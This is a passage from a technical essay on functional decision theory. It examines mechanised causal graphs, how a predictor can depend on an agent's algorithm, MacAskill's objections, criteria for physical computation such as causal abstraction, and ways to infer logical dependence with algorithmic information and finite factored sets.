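In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli add such variables systematically. Their graphs have two levels. Each ordinary variable V has exactly one "mechanism" parent, Ṽ, whose value determines the probabilities of V given its ordinary parents. This resembles Pearl's use of F to represent a change to a variable's function. For a decision D, the mechanism D̃ is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what she does given each possible observation.

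In the graph of Newcomb's problem, the decision D and the prediction P both have arrows to the utility U. The decision rule D̃ has an arrow to D and another to P̃, the mechanism of the prediction, and P̃ has an arrow to P. The rule therefore replaces the vague "disposition" that usually explains the correlation between D and P. Intervening on D removes the arrow from D̃ to D and has no effect on P, but intervening on D̃ changes both the decision and the prediction.

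FDT then becomes the instruction to choose the decision rule with the highest value of

E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

This formula simplifies Yudkowsky and Soares's version, which sets the function's output only for the observation the agent has actually made. It also doesn't specify what kind of graph to use. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish a physical graph, which has Pearl's ordinary causal arrows, from a "logical-causal" one, in which one rule can depend on another because both follow from the same code.

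They classify theories by whether the agent conditions, intervenes in a physical graph or intervenes in a logical one. They also separate "updateful" theories, which evaluate acts given what the agent has observed, from "updateless" ones, which evaluate whole rules without taking that into account. Combining the two distinctions gives six theories.

| Theory | Method | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
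|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on the act | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervene on the act in a physical graph | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Intervene on the act in a logical graph | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Condition on the rule | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Intervene on the rule in a physical graph | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Intervene on the rule in a logical graph | One box | Cooperate |

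Updateful FDT still intervenes on the act, but it reverses the arrow between the rule and the act, on the grounds that choosing an act logically affects what the rule must be. It gives the same answers as FDT in both problems. Updateless CDT intervenes on the rule instead and keeps physical arrows, so it recommends one-boxing but not cooperating with a twin.

### The twins as a test

In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents have the same source code. The code compiles into a decision rule on each machine, and an agent can find out what her rule does only by deciding. In the physical graph, a node S for the shared source code has arrows to the agent's rule D̃ and her twin's rule T̃. Each rule has an arrow to the act of the agent who uses it.

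Intervening on D̃ in this graph means changing how the code compiles on one machine. Surgery deletes the arrow from S to D̃ and leaves T̃ unchanged. The agent therefore assigns the same probability to her twin cooperating whichever rule she considers, and rules that defect are worth $1,000 more. Spohn's method has the same limitation. One twin's decision doesn't cause the other's, so the decisions are related through a common cause that neither twin chooses, as in Eells's graph.

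The agent could move the surgery back again, to the shared code S. Changing S would change both rules, so she would cooperate. But this works only if the twins have a common physical source. Two teams that had never been in contact might write the same program, just as Altair's Mayan and Chinese engineers built machines that found the same product. The agent would then have no physical event upstream of both rules to intervene on.

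The physical graph can be wrong even without surgery. Suppose the agent has read the code, so she knows the value of S, but she still can't tell what the code will do. The Markov condition then implies that the two rules are independent, although she is certain that they are the same. The physical graph was wrong in the same way about the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune.

The logical graph has an arrow from D̃ to T̃. Intervening on D̃ now means changing how the code compiles everywhere, so the twin's rule changes too and the agent cooperates. Yudkowsky represents the same dependence with arrows from a shared computation node to each twin's choice. Here the agent's own rule takes the place of that node. The arrow from D̃ to T̃ gives the right answer only because whoever drew it already knew that the two rules must match.

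MacDermott and colleagues compare how agents could learn the graphs they need. For CDT, an experimenter could find similar agents facing the same problem, randomly assign each an act and record the results, provided that no predictor could foresee the assignments. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would randomly assign decision rules instead. No such experiment could show what would happen if every copy of some code compiled differently, because nobody can make that happen. They therefore think FDT needs a formal theory of logical causality. Without one, they cannot explain how an FDT agent could learn the effects of her interventions, even in principle.

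Updateless EDT avoids this difficulty because it needs only correlations between rules and outcomes, which an agent could estimate by watching others like her. MacDermott and colleagues call it "probably an adequate substitute for FDT" and think the two theories disagree only about cases that philosophers suspect are ill-defined, such as the smoking lesion. But an agent with a new program and no record of similar agents has to infer her correlation with her twin by reasoning about what the program will do.

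## What counts as the same computation

Anyone who draws a graph with computation nodes has to decide which nodes have arrows to which physical systems. For two identical calculators, or twins who share source code, the answer is part of the problem description. In most other cases the question is open, because other people reason only roughly as the agent does and predictors use their own methods.

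### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between a function and the systems that compute it "subjunctive dependence". Two calculators of different designs both depend on the sum they are computing, even if they have no common origin, like Altair's Mayan and Chinese machines.

A scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays, so her note depends causally on the display. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the note also depends subjunctively on the display, because she would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. They therefore treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. The calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so neither colour depends on the other.

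The scribe doesn't compute a sum, so she fits only a broader definition, under which a system depends on a function whenever the system would behave differently if the function's output were different. FDT relies on this definition. Using it to decide where to draw arrows is circular, because we were drawing the graph to work out what would be different.

The example of the pink calculators doesn't give us a rule either. Buying a green calculator to replace one of them wouldn't change the other's colour, but changing one machine also wouldn't change the other's sum. To treat colours and sums alike, we would have to ask whether some function determines both colours, as it would if two factories ran the same program to choose a colour. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by calling the match a coincidence, which assumes there is no such function without giving a way to check.

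### Predicting without copying

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, it is enough for the predictor in Newcomb's problem to have an accurate representation of the agent's decision function, such as a mental model or notes on scratch paper. She does not have to run the function itself.

Yudkowsky illustrates how this can work with a story about Gauss. A teacher punished the young Gauss by making him add up the numbers from 1 to 100, and he answered 5050 at once because the numbers form 50 pairs that each add up to 101. His shortcut perfectly predicts the result of the long addition without repeating any of its steps. When someone can prove that two computations have the same output, Yudkowsky puts them under a single node, since any probability for one output must also hold for the other. A predictor who simulates an agent but leaves out details that provably make no difference therefore belongs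 under the agent's node.

Usually nobody has such a proof. Suppose that Andy, whose mind runs on a computer, faces Newcomb's problem in a room with green walls. The predictor runs a million simulations of him in rooms of every colour except green, and 99.9% of them take only box B. The predictor can then be 99.9% confident that Andy will too. This assumes that Andy doesn't know that green marks the real room, since he might then decide differently there. It also assumes that his choice is stable under tiny disturbances. If they split the simulations 70 to 30, the predictor can be only 70% confident.

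The colour of the walls is one of Andy's inputs, so strictly speaking the Andy in the green room is not running the same computation as any of the million simulations. The prediction succeeds because these computations very probably have the same output.

### An arrow to the prediction

If the prediction and the agent's computation share a node, the predictor can never be wrong, and if they have separate, unconnected nodes, the prediction is no better than a guess. Neither graph can represent a predictor who is right 999 times in 1,000. To represent one, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction, which he treats as an ordinary physical variable with a probability for each output the computation might have. Yudkowsky and Soares get the same effect with an extra node called "Accurate", which is true 99% of the time. The prediction matches the agent's disposition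 when this node is true and is the opposite when it is false.

Yudkowsky gives two main reasons for this arrangement. First, the predictor would change her simulation if someone changed a parameter in Andy's algorithm, but changing her simulation would not affect Andy. Second, whether her approximation goes wrong in this case is a fact about the world that someone could discover. Her method would need its own computation node only if it ran in more than one place that mattered.

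He admits that this reasoning is "somewhat ad-hoc" and blames the poor fit between Bayesian networks and mathematical propositions. He thinks we should abandon the arrow and look for something better if it ever leads someone to give a high probability to a world she can know to be improbable.

A predictor's good track record doesn't determine the probabilities on the arrow. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 players take one box. A predictor who writes "one box" every time is right 99.9% of the time, but her predictions don't depend on anyone's decision. An agent who faces her should take both boxes, since box B is full anyway. The arrow needs a separate accuracy for each choice, which for this predictor is 100% for one-boxers and 0% for two-boxers. The "Accurate" node gives both choices the same accuracy, 99%, which assumes that the predictor responds to the agent.

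### Predictors that use something else

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that most predictors would not represent the agent's algorithm. A predictor might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English two. She might instead know how the agent has chosen in the past, or have painted the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour to tempt the agent. Functional decision theory (FDT) would apparently treat these correlations like the one between smoking and the lesion, and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill objects that the intuition for one-boxing, which was supposed to motivate FDT, never depended on how the predictor made her predictions.

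In comments on the critique, several readers replied that taking both boxes is right when the predictor bases its prediction on nationality. An English player will find box B empty whatever she does. Taking both boxes is right even under EDT, because once she knows she is English, taking only box B is no evidence that it is full.

This reply works for any feature that the agent knows she has, but not for a hidden one, such as a brain chemical that she can't detect and that accompanies one-boxing 99% of the time. In that case, EDT would recommend taking one box and FDT two. Abram Demski, a supporter of FDT who commented on MacAskill's draft, is willing to accept such results. He distinguishes "evidential" Newcomb problems from "functional" ones and thinks that FDT need not recommend one-boxing in every evidential problem. He also suggests that some apparently statistical predictions depend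 partly on the agent's reasoning. For example, perhaps a tenth of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that helps explain why this agent takes two boxes. If her function returned "one box", theirs might too, which could slightly change what a predictor expects of Scots.

MacAskill next objects that FDT draws a sharp line where there isn't one. Suppose that some physical process both inclines people to take one box and puts the money in it. FDT recommends two boxes. Now suppose that an observer inspects the process and puts money in the box if the process will lead the person to take one box. FDT presumably recommends one box. We can imagine a series of cases between these two, in which the observer understands less and less of what they are doing. FDT's advice has to switch somewhere in the series, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much.

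One commenter, who had edited Soares and Levinstein's paper, replied that sensible decisions often switch suddenly. If the price of one hotel gradually rises, a traveller will at some point choose the other. But the traveller switches when the hotels are about equally good, whereas if dependence is all or nothing, the advantage of taking one box jumps from −$1,000 to $979,000 as soon as an observer with 99% accuracy counts as dependent.

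The agent can avoid this jump by adding a gating variable that represents whether the prediction depends on her function. The advantage of taking one box then rises smoothly with the probability of that dependence. This is a good answer if she is unsure how the observer works. But if she knows exactly how he works and still can't say whether he is predicting her, she has no obvious way to choose that probability.

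### Fathers, sons and coloured walls

A node can also include too much. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines a man who is deciding whether to have children and is certain they would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, and he has a much worse life than a follower of CDT.

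The argument requires father and son to share a node. In FDT's rule, the node's name includes the agent's beliefs and observations, and the father's surely differed from the son's. A supporter of FDT could therefore reply that they ran different computations. But by that standard, the Andy in the green room would also be running a different computation from his simulations in blue and red rooms, and the prediction would no longer depend on his choice.

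Schwarz raises the general problem in his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT returns a different act for one problem can keep its answers to other problems fixed. If she can't, she may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. If she keeps them all fixed, she can't account for a predictor who studies her in slightly different rooms. FDT needs a rule for which differences between inputs matter, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't provide one.

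### Two sign conventions

MacAskill's deepest objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that its use of the minus sign is reversed, so it shows −7336 when the ordinary one shows 7336, and vice versa. If the minus sign means the same thing abroad, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If foreigners instead write a minus sign in front of positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

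MacAskill thinks that whether the machines run the same computation depends on how we interpret their displays, not on anything about the machines themselves. If so, whether a predictor's simulation ran the agent's algorithm also depends on interpretation. FDT would then recommend taking one box or two depending on which interpretation we use.

A commenter on the critique replied that the calculators are "clearly isomorphic", like calculators that use different number systems. If a simulation outputs "deux boîtes" where the agent outputs "two boxes", the agent should still compare the case where both choose two boxes with the case where both choose one.

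The structural equations support this reply. Let O_P stand for the unknown value of 6288 + 1048. The ordinary display has the equation O₁ = O_P and the foreign one has O₂ = −O_P. Someone who can't decide between 7336 and 7326 will expect the displays to show either 7336 and −7336 or 7326 and −7326, whatever foreigners mean by the sign. She can treat the foreign machine as running a different algorithm and give it a second node, but unless she connects the two nodes, her probabilities for the pair of displays will be wrong. Likewise, the chain of events that follows the simulation puts the money in box B, whatever the simulation's symbols mean.

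The premise behind the example is harder to dismiss than the example itself. MacAskill points out that most accounts of physical computation rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones, and that many mappings are usually available. Some process in the US economy might therefore happen to match the agent's algorithm. If she supposed that her algorithm had a different output, she would also have to imagine a different economy, even though the economy is irrelevant to her choice between the boxes.

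Demski agrees that a successful account must avoid this consequence, and considers the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He offers two partial defences. First, probabilities are already partly subjective, so judgments about logical dependence could be too. Second, anyone who thinks that suffering depends on which computations a brain performs must already accept that there is a fact about which ones it performs. The second defence doesn't work for people who reject that view of the mind.

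### Does a stone add?

Philosophers of mind have argued about such mappings for decades. In 1967 Hilary Putnam proposed that a physical system implements a computation if its states can be matched to the computation's states so that each physical step corresponds to a computational one. Putnam himself in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this requirement is so weak that it makes implementation trivial.

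A stone in the sun might warm from 10 degrees at noon to 12 at one o'clock and 14 at two. If we label 10 degrees "7, 8 and 6 entered", 12 "15 so far" and 14 "total 21", the stone has passed through the right states in the right order, so on the weak requirement it has added the three numbers. With different labels, the same warming would count as adding any other three numbers. *Physical Computing* (2022) describes this result as a form of pancomputationalism, the view that virtually every physical system computes something. A causal graph would then need an arrow from the agent's decision computation to every stone.

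In 1996 David Chalmers proposed a stricter requirement. The computation's state has several parts, and each must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. The physical parts must also influence one another in the same pattern as the computation's parts. The stone doesn't meet this requirement because it has one temperature and no separate part for the running total.

### Matching interventions

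Recent work makes Chalmers's requirement precise with the tools of causal modelling. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, draw on a theory of causal abstraction that Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, among others, developed for relating detailed causal models to simpler ones. They describe the physical system and the program each as a causal model with structural equations. A map τ translates states of the system into states of the program, and a map ω translates interventions on the system into interventions on the program. For every intervention i that ω covers, the maps must satisfy

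τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the physical system, H is the program, and "Run" means calculating the value of every variable. We can intervene on the system, let it run and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention first and run the program. Both routes must lead to the same place.

For example, suppose a program adds three numbers in two steps, S = A + B and then T = S + C. One machine has a dial for each number, two inner wheels for the tens and units of the running total, and a display. When the wheels show t and u, the mapping assigns S the value 10t + u. It assigns A, B, C and T the values shown on the dials and display. A second machine has the same dials and display but only one inner wheel, which adds B and C before the machine adds A. Suppose we set the dials to 7, 8 and 6, then force the inner wheels to show 20.

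| | Inner number | Total | Total after forcing the inner number to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 15 | 21 | 26 |
| Machine that adds A and B first | 15 | 21 | 26 |
| Machine that adds B and C first | 14 | 21 | 27 |

The machine that adds A and B first matches the program in this case, but to pass the test it must match for every setting of the dials and wheels. The stone fails the test because, if someone heats it at one o'clock to a temperature that stands for "20 so far", its temperature at two o'clock will depend on the weather and not on the number 6.

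The machine that adds B and C first always shows the right total, but we can't read its inner wheel as S. A reading of 14 would have to stand for 15 when the dials are set to 7, 8 and 6, but for 9 when they are set to 1, 8 and 6. The test can therefore distinguish two ways of getting the same answer, which is impossible from the totals alone.

### The choice of mapping

A more permissive mapping removes the distinction. If w is the inner wheel's reading, we can define a new quantity S\* = w − C + A. With 7, 8 and 6 on the dials, S\* is 14 − 6 + 7 = 15, as in the program. To set S\* to 20, an experimenter turns the wheel to 20 + 6 − 7 = 19, and the machine shows 7 + 19 = 26. This works for all numbers, so under this mapping the machine that adds B and C first also implements the program that adds A and B first. The intervention is stranger, though, because the wheel's setting now has to depend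 on two of the dials.

Geiger and colleagues construct a logic circuit with the same property and ask whether we would want to say it implements the program. Their definition doesn't settle this because it depends on which translations are permitted, and they leave that open. The definition also relates two causal models, so someone must choose variables for the physical object before applying it.

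Their examples from artificial neural networks show that banning translations would be too strict. The test is practical for these networks because researchers can set any internal value. One network had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for instance whether the objects match in both pairs. An obvious program compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. The researchers couldn't find this program in the network by treating groups of units as the program's variables, but they found it after a rotation, which replaces the units' values with weighted sums of them. Many researchers accept linear translations of this kind, though some consider them too permissive and others too restrictive. The formula for S\* is also linear, so a rule that allowed every linear translation would allow the odd reading of the adding machine.

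Causal abstraction nevertheless answers part of MacAskill's objection. The foreign calculator passes the test whether we read it as adding or as adding and reversing the sign, and both readings lead to the same predictions. A stretch of economic history that happens to match one run of the agent's algorithm fails, as the stone does, unless we allow a mapping contrived to make it pass. If an office ran her decision function on her inputs and passed the test under a simple mapping, it would be a copy of her, and an FDT agent should take its behaviour into account. The rest of the objection stands, because nobody has a principled definition of "simple" or "contrived". Geiger and colleagues suggest studying such questions in connection with prediction and generalisation. That may be enough for explaining how a mind works, but an agent choosing between boxes needs to know which mappings she should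 take into account.

### Shortcuts and near-copies

The test is also too strict for FDT in one way. The two adding machines always give the same total, so their displays belong under one node even if the machines take different steps. Gauss's shortcut and the long addition are a more extreme case. A modeller can ignore the steps and compare only inputs and outputs, but then she needs to know that the outputs agree for every input. The physical test can match a machine to a program, but experiments on the hardware check one input at a time, and showing that two programs always agree is a mathematical problem. There is a proof that Gauss's shortcut, n(n + 1)/2, always works for sums from 1 to n, but no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function.

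Near-copies are harder still. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that matches a program on all but one input. Strictly, the network implements a different program that includes the exception, but they note that the original program might still explain more, because it is simpler or because the wider system treats the exception as an error and tends to correct it. This reasoning suits a calculator with an occasional fault, but doesn't help with a person who reasons much as the agent does except for deliberately weighing one consideration differently.

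Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that a full specification of FDT needs a theory of "algorithmic similarity". Critics still raise this problem. The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) asks whether changing one's own algorithm would also change the algorithm of a brother, of an almost exact copy, or of the next version of the same AI model. A gating variable can represent an agent's uncertainty about whether her brother runs the same computation as she does, but it doesn't help when she knows that he runs a slightly different one.

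Yudkowsky's arrow could represent the brother if she had a probability for his choice given each output of her own computation. She might estimate these probabilities from how often they have agreed in the past. But some of that agreement may have nothing to do with their reasoning. If the smoking lesion runs in the family, for example, they will tend to make the same choice about smoking for a reason she should ignore under FDT.

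## The direction of dependence between mathematical facts

Most of the computation nodes so far have arrows only to physical systems, such as displays and choices. Some decision problems also need an arrow between two mathematical facts. In MacDermott and colleagues' logical graph of the twin prisoner's dilemma, for example, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to her twin's. If the arrow ran the other way, surgery on her own rule would delete it, and she would defect.

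The direction of dependence sometimes seems obvious. According to *Operationalizing FDT*, the fact that an agent's algorithm takes one box causes the predictor to put the million in the box, and not the reverse. The post also gives the mathematical example that exactly two pairs of positive powers of 3 and 5 differ by 2 (3 and 5, and 27 and 25). It is natural to say that there are two pairs partly because 27 − 25 = 2, but odd to say that 27 − 25 = 2 because there are two pairs.

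Finding a method that reproduces such judgments is harder. Experiments don't help because nobody can change a product and see what else changes, and dates don't help because products don't happen at particular times. But people who are unsure about mathematical facts assign probabilities to them, and researchers often use patterns of probabilistic independence to infer the direction of arrows in causal graphs of physical systems.

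### "Both" and "exactly one"

Let A be the claim that a certain far-off digit of pi is even, B the same claim about another far-off digit, and C the claim "A and B". Someone who can't calculate either digit gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each and treats them as independent, so C gets a probability of 1/4.

Suppose she learns that C is false. Three of the four equally likely combinations remain, and A is true in only one of them, so its probability falls to 1/3. If she then learns that B is true, the probability of A falls to 0. If she instead learns that B is false, the probability of A returns to 1/2. A and B were independent at first, but they are dependent once she knows that C is false.

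This is the pattern of the collision A → C ← B rather than a chain or fork through C, so we can identify C as the common effect from the probabilities, without intervening on anything.

This inference needs one more assumption, because a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables can fit any distribution. Suppose that arrows run from C to A, from C to B and from A to B. This graph can fit too, but only with probabilities that cancel exactly to make A and B independent. If A had a probability of 0.4 instead of 1/3 when C is false, and the graph's other probabilities stayed the same, A and B would no longer be independent. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) describes the usual assumption, called faithfulness, under which we prefer a graph whose structure implies all the independences in the data. If the conditional probabilities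 vary separately over a continuous range, an exact cancellation has probability zero.

Now let D be the claim that exactly one of the two digits is even.

| A | B | D | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | 1/4 |
| True | False | True | 1/4 |
| False | True | True | 1/4 |
| False | False | False | 1/4 |

Each claim has a probability of 1/2, any two of them are independent, and any two determine the third. D is true when exactly one of A and B is true, but A is also true when exactly one of B and D is true, so the collision could be at any of the three claims. None of the three graphs is faithful. For example, A → D ← B implies that A and B are independent, but it doesn't imply that A and D are independent, although they are.

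The graphs imply different effects for interventions. Surgery on A changes D but not B in A → D ← B, and changes B but not D in A → B ← D. An agent who controlled A would need to know which graph to use.

The tie depends on the probabilities being exactly one half. If each digit had a 60% chance of being even, D would have a 40% probability when A is true and a 60% probability when A is false. A and B would then be the only independent pair, and D would again be the common effect. Physical variables rarely have probabilities of exactly one half, but one half seems to be the right probability for the parity of a far-off digit of pi.

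### Going back to before the answer was known

*Operationalizing FDT* suggests taking the probabilities from the agent's own model of the world. She writes down an intuitive guess at the graph, checks whether the facts are independent where the graph implies they should be, and revises the graph until they are. The post acknowledges that a proper formalization would not need the initial guess.

The check doesn't work once she knows the answers, because certainty removes the correlations and a graph with no arrows then fits perfectly. The post therefore proposes that she rewind her model to an earlier state or erase the arguments that settled the question, but warns that an otherwise reasonable model might not support this. Rewinding is natural with a logical inductor, whose prices for mathematical claims change each day, because she could use its prices from an earlier day.

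The modeller would still have to choose which day's prices to use. Suppose by day 100 the inductor has learned that C means "A and B" but nothing about the digits. That day's prices show the collision. On day 200 the inductor learns that the digits are not both even, and the prices of A and B fall to about 33 cents each. A and B are now dependent and C no longer varies, so a modeller who used that day's prices would draw an arrow between A and B. On day 1, the inductor may not yet have connected C with A and B, and the theory doesn't guarantee sensible prices so early. The right day comes after the inductor has learned how the facts are related but before it has learned the facts themselves. A large graph may have no single day that suits every fact in it.

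In this story the inductor learned about C before A or B. The order in which a reasoner discovers facts is therefore a poor guide to which facts depend on which. Similarly, someone who reads a product off a calculator learns the answer before any of the intermediate sums.

### Shared information without probabilities

The post's other proposal works even for someone who knows all the facts. It adapts a theory that Janzing and Schölkopf developed for inferring causal links between single objects, such as two suspiciously similar texts. The Kolmogorov complexity K(X) of a string of symbols X is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is

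I(X : Y) = K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y)

where K(X, Y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both. It measures how much space one can save by describing the strings together. If two students hand in the same essay, and nobody can compress it below 10,000 bits, each copy takes 10,000 bits to describe, but so do both copies together. Their mutual information is therefore about 10,000 bits, which is good evidence that one student copied the other or that both copied someone else.

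The algorithmic Markov condition applies this measure to graphs. Given the shortest description of its parents, each string must have no further information in common with its non-descendants. It follows that

K(x₁, …, xₙ) = K(x₁ | pa₁\*) + … + K(xₙ | paₙ\*)

where paⱼ\* is the shortest description of the parents of xⱼ. (These equations hold up to a constant that doesn't depend on the strings.) This is the counterpart of Pearl's formula for a joint distribution, except that it adds lengths instead of multiplying probabilities.

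The condition doesn't fix the direction of an arrow between two strings. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains that describing X and then Y takes the same total length as describing Y and then X. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore also prefer graphs whose separate mechanisms have the simplest descriptions. For example, a particle might start at position z and, at every step, move one place to the right with probability q or otherwise to the left. Describing this process forwards requires z and q. Describing it backwards requires the distribution of the final position, which depends on both z and q, and a rule for stepping back, which also depends on z. The backward description therefore contains z twice, which counts against it.

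An example from Janzing and Schölkopf shows a problem with applying the theory to mathematics. Two people each write down the same 1,000 binary digits, beginning 11001001. They appear to have communicated, until somebody notices that these are the digits of pi. A short program can print them, so K is small for each string, and the strings can't share more information than they contain. Janzing and Schölkopf reasonably conclude that the agreement is not good evidence of contact. But the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune also agree because each works out the same answer. Yudkowsky's computation node represents their agreement, which is insignificant by this measure of shared information.

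Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. Janzing and Schölkopf discuss a version that counts only programs that finish within a time limit. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this version would be computable, but the information X contains about Y could differ from the information Y contains about X.

### Proofs with parts in common

*Operationalizing FDT* replaces programs with proofs. Two facts count as dependent if the shortest proof of both is shorter than their separate shortest proofs combined. Suppose one theorem takes 400 lines to prove and another takes 300, but both proofs use the same 250-line argument. Proving both takes 450 lines, so the overlap is 250. People often become confident of a claim without a proof, so the post would extend the measure to heuristic arguments. Its author would want to check that the resulting graphs match intuition.

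We can try such a check on the two digits of pi. Suppose that A and B are both true, and that their proofs take 400 and 300 lines and have nothing in common. C then takes about 700 lines to prove, and the overlap between A and B is zero. If we grant C as a premise, A and B each follow in one line, and the overlap is still zero. If C is a common effect of A and B, they should have become dependent given C, but they didn't, so the measure can't rule out the chain A → C → B.

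Now suppose that A is true and B is false, and that disproving B takes 300 lines. If we are given that C is false, proving A also disproves B. Establishing both facts then takes about 400 lines instead of 700, and this time the overlap of about 300 lines reveals the collision. But C means "A and B" in both cases, so the direction of the arrows should not depend on which digits are even.

Another objection, from a commenter on the post, is that the measure misses negative dependence. Two claims can count against each other, so that P(A and B) is less than P(A) × P(B). But the overlap can never be negative, because a proof of A followed by a proof of B always proves both.

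Suppose the woman knows that exactly three of ten hidden digits are 7s. Learning that the first is a 7 lowers her probability that the second is a 7 from 30% to 22%. If both turn out to be 7s and their proofs have nothing in common, the two facts are independent according to the measure. Comparing a proof of one claim with a disproof of the other can't reveal the negative dependence, because a true claim has no disproof.

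### Finite factored sets

Mathematical facts often determine one another, which is a problem for Pearl's graphs even when the probabilities are right. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a list of numbers, their average, and a noisy measurement of the average. The measurement is independent of the list given the average. It is also independent of the average given the list, because the list determines the average. But any graph that implied both independences would also imply that the measurement is independent of the list and the average together, which is false. So no graph satisfies both the Markov condition and faithfulness in this example.

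Soon after discovering logical induction, Scott Garrabrant considered using Pearl's methods to infer "logical causality" from an inductor's probabilities. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, writes that this approach now looks "doomed to fail" because so many of the variables determine one another. The paper replaces graphs with finite factored sets.

A finite factored set starts with a list of possibilities instead of a list of variables. Suppose there are four possibilities, the pairs of bits 00, 01, 10 and 11. A factorization is a set of variables, called factors, whose values can combine freely, with each combination picking out exactly one possibility. For example, the first and second bits are a factorization, and so are the first bit and whether the two bits match. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Garrabrant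 defines two relations in terms of histories:

- Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- One variable is before another if its history is part of the other's, and strictly before it if the other's history also contains something more.

Garrabrant proved that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every distribution in which the factors are independent. The result also covers independence given a third variable, so it serves the same purpose as a standard theorem about causal graphs.

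His simplest example uses the two bits. We can add invented numbers, so that the first bit is 1 with probability 70% and the second matches it with probability 90%, whatever the first bit is.

| Bits | Probability |
|---|---|
| 11 | 63% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 01 | 3% |
| 00 | 27% |

A modeller who considers only the two bits sees that they are correlated but can't tell which comes first. Garrabrant's method also considers variables defined from the bits, including whether they match. The chance of a match is 90% whether the first bit is 0 or 1, but it is 95% if the second bit is 1 and 79% if it is 0. Whether the bits match is therefore independent of the first bit but not of the second.

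The method treats the independence as a sign that the first bit and the match are orthogonal, meaning that their histories have no factors in common. The second bit and the match together determine the first bit, so every factor in the first bit's history must be in the history of the second bit or of the match. None is in the history of the match, so they are all in the history of the second bit. By the same argument, the second bit's history also contains the match's history. The match isn't a constant, so its history contains at least one factor, which is in the second bit's history but not in the first bit's. The first bit is therefore strictly before the second.

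This argument works for every factored set that fits the example, so it doesn't assume that the first bit is a factor. In a natural reading of the example, someone wrote down the first bit and then made a slightly unreliable copy. If a third bit copies the second with the same error rate, the method can put all three in order.

"Before" can mean "more basic" here, rather than "earlier in time". Garrabrant describes a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. Someone could also describe the symbol as "bleen" if it is blue and 0, or green and 1, but colour and number are before bleenness because they are more basic and bleenness is computed from them. This meaning suits mathematical facts, which have no dates. In the example with the digits of pi, if A and B are the factors, C has both in its history and comes after each.

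Histories can also explain why A and B become dependent when someone learns that C is false. *Factored space models* gives a similar example, in which someone tosses two coins and learns that they landed the same way. The first coin's history contains only its own toss at first, but given this information it contains both tosses, because neither coin can vary independently of the other. The histories of the two coins therefore overlap.

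Garrabrant describes the "exactly one" case as a major obstacle to using factored sets for logical causality. If the four possible values of two bits are equally likely, then the first bit, the second bit and whether they match are pairwise independent, but any two of these variables determine the third. A factored set can use only one pair of the variables as its factors, and the independence of the other two pairs is then a coincidence. Garrabrant expects four equally likely possibilities to come up often in logical induction, at least approximately, and doesn't know how to infer the order of dependence when they do.

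### Unravelling loops

An agent chooses an act because of the effects she expects, so the effects can seem to come both before and after her decision. Garrabrant suggests that this apparent loop arises from confusing the effects with the agent's model of them. The model is a coarser version of the later state of the world, with most of the detail missing. It can come before the decision, which can come before the detailed effects.

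Factored sets allow this because a coarse variable never comes after a finer one that determines it. The finer variable's history must contain everything needed to work out the coarser one. In a causal graph, by contrast, an arrow would normally run from the finer variable to the coarser one, for instance from the energies of all the particles in a gas to its temperature.

The same idea applies to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the factors are the output of the agent's decision rule (R), whether the predictor makes a mistake (E), and the details of how the agent moves (M).

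| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| Whether she takes one box or both | R |
| The prediction | R, E |
| The complete scene at the boxes, including the money | R, E, M |

In the order of dependence, her bare choice comes before the prediction, and the prediction comes before the complete scene, so there is no loop. The physical act of reaching for a box still happens last in time.

However, this order doesn't explain why she should take the prediction into account when she chooses. Suppose a lesion completely determines whether people smoke, and the lesion and independent bad luck together determine whether they get cancer. The history of smoking contains only the lesion, while the history of cancer contains the lesion and the bad luck. Smoking is therefore before cancer in Garrabrant's sense, although smoking doesn't cause cancer in this example. If some people smoke for unrelated reasons,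 those reasons join the history of smoking and neither variable is before the other. The treatment of Newcomb's problem has the same weakness, since it depends on the agent's rule completely determining her choice. Garrabrant only speculates that factored sets may provide the tools to straighten out the loops.

### From order to intervention

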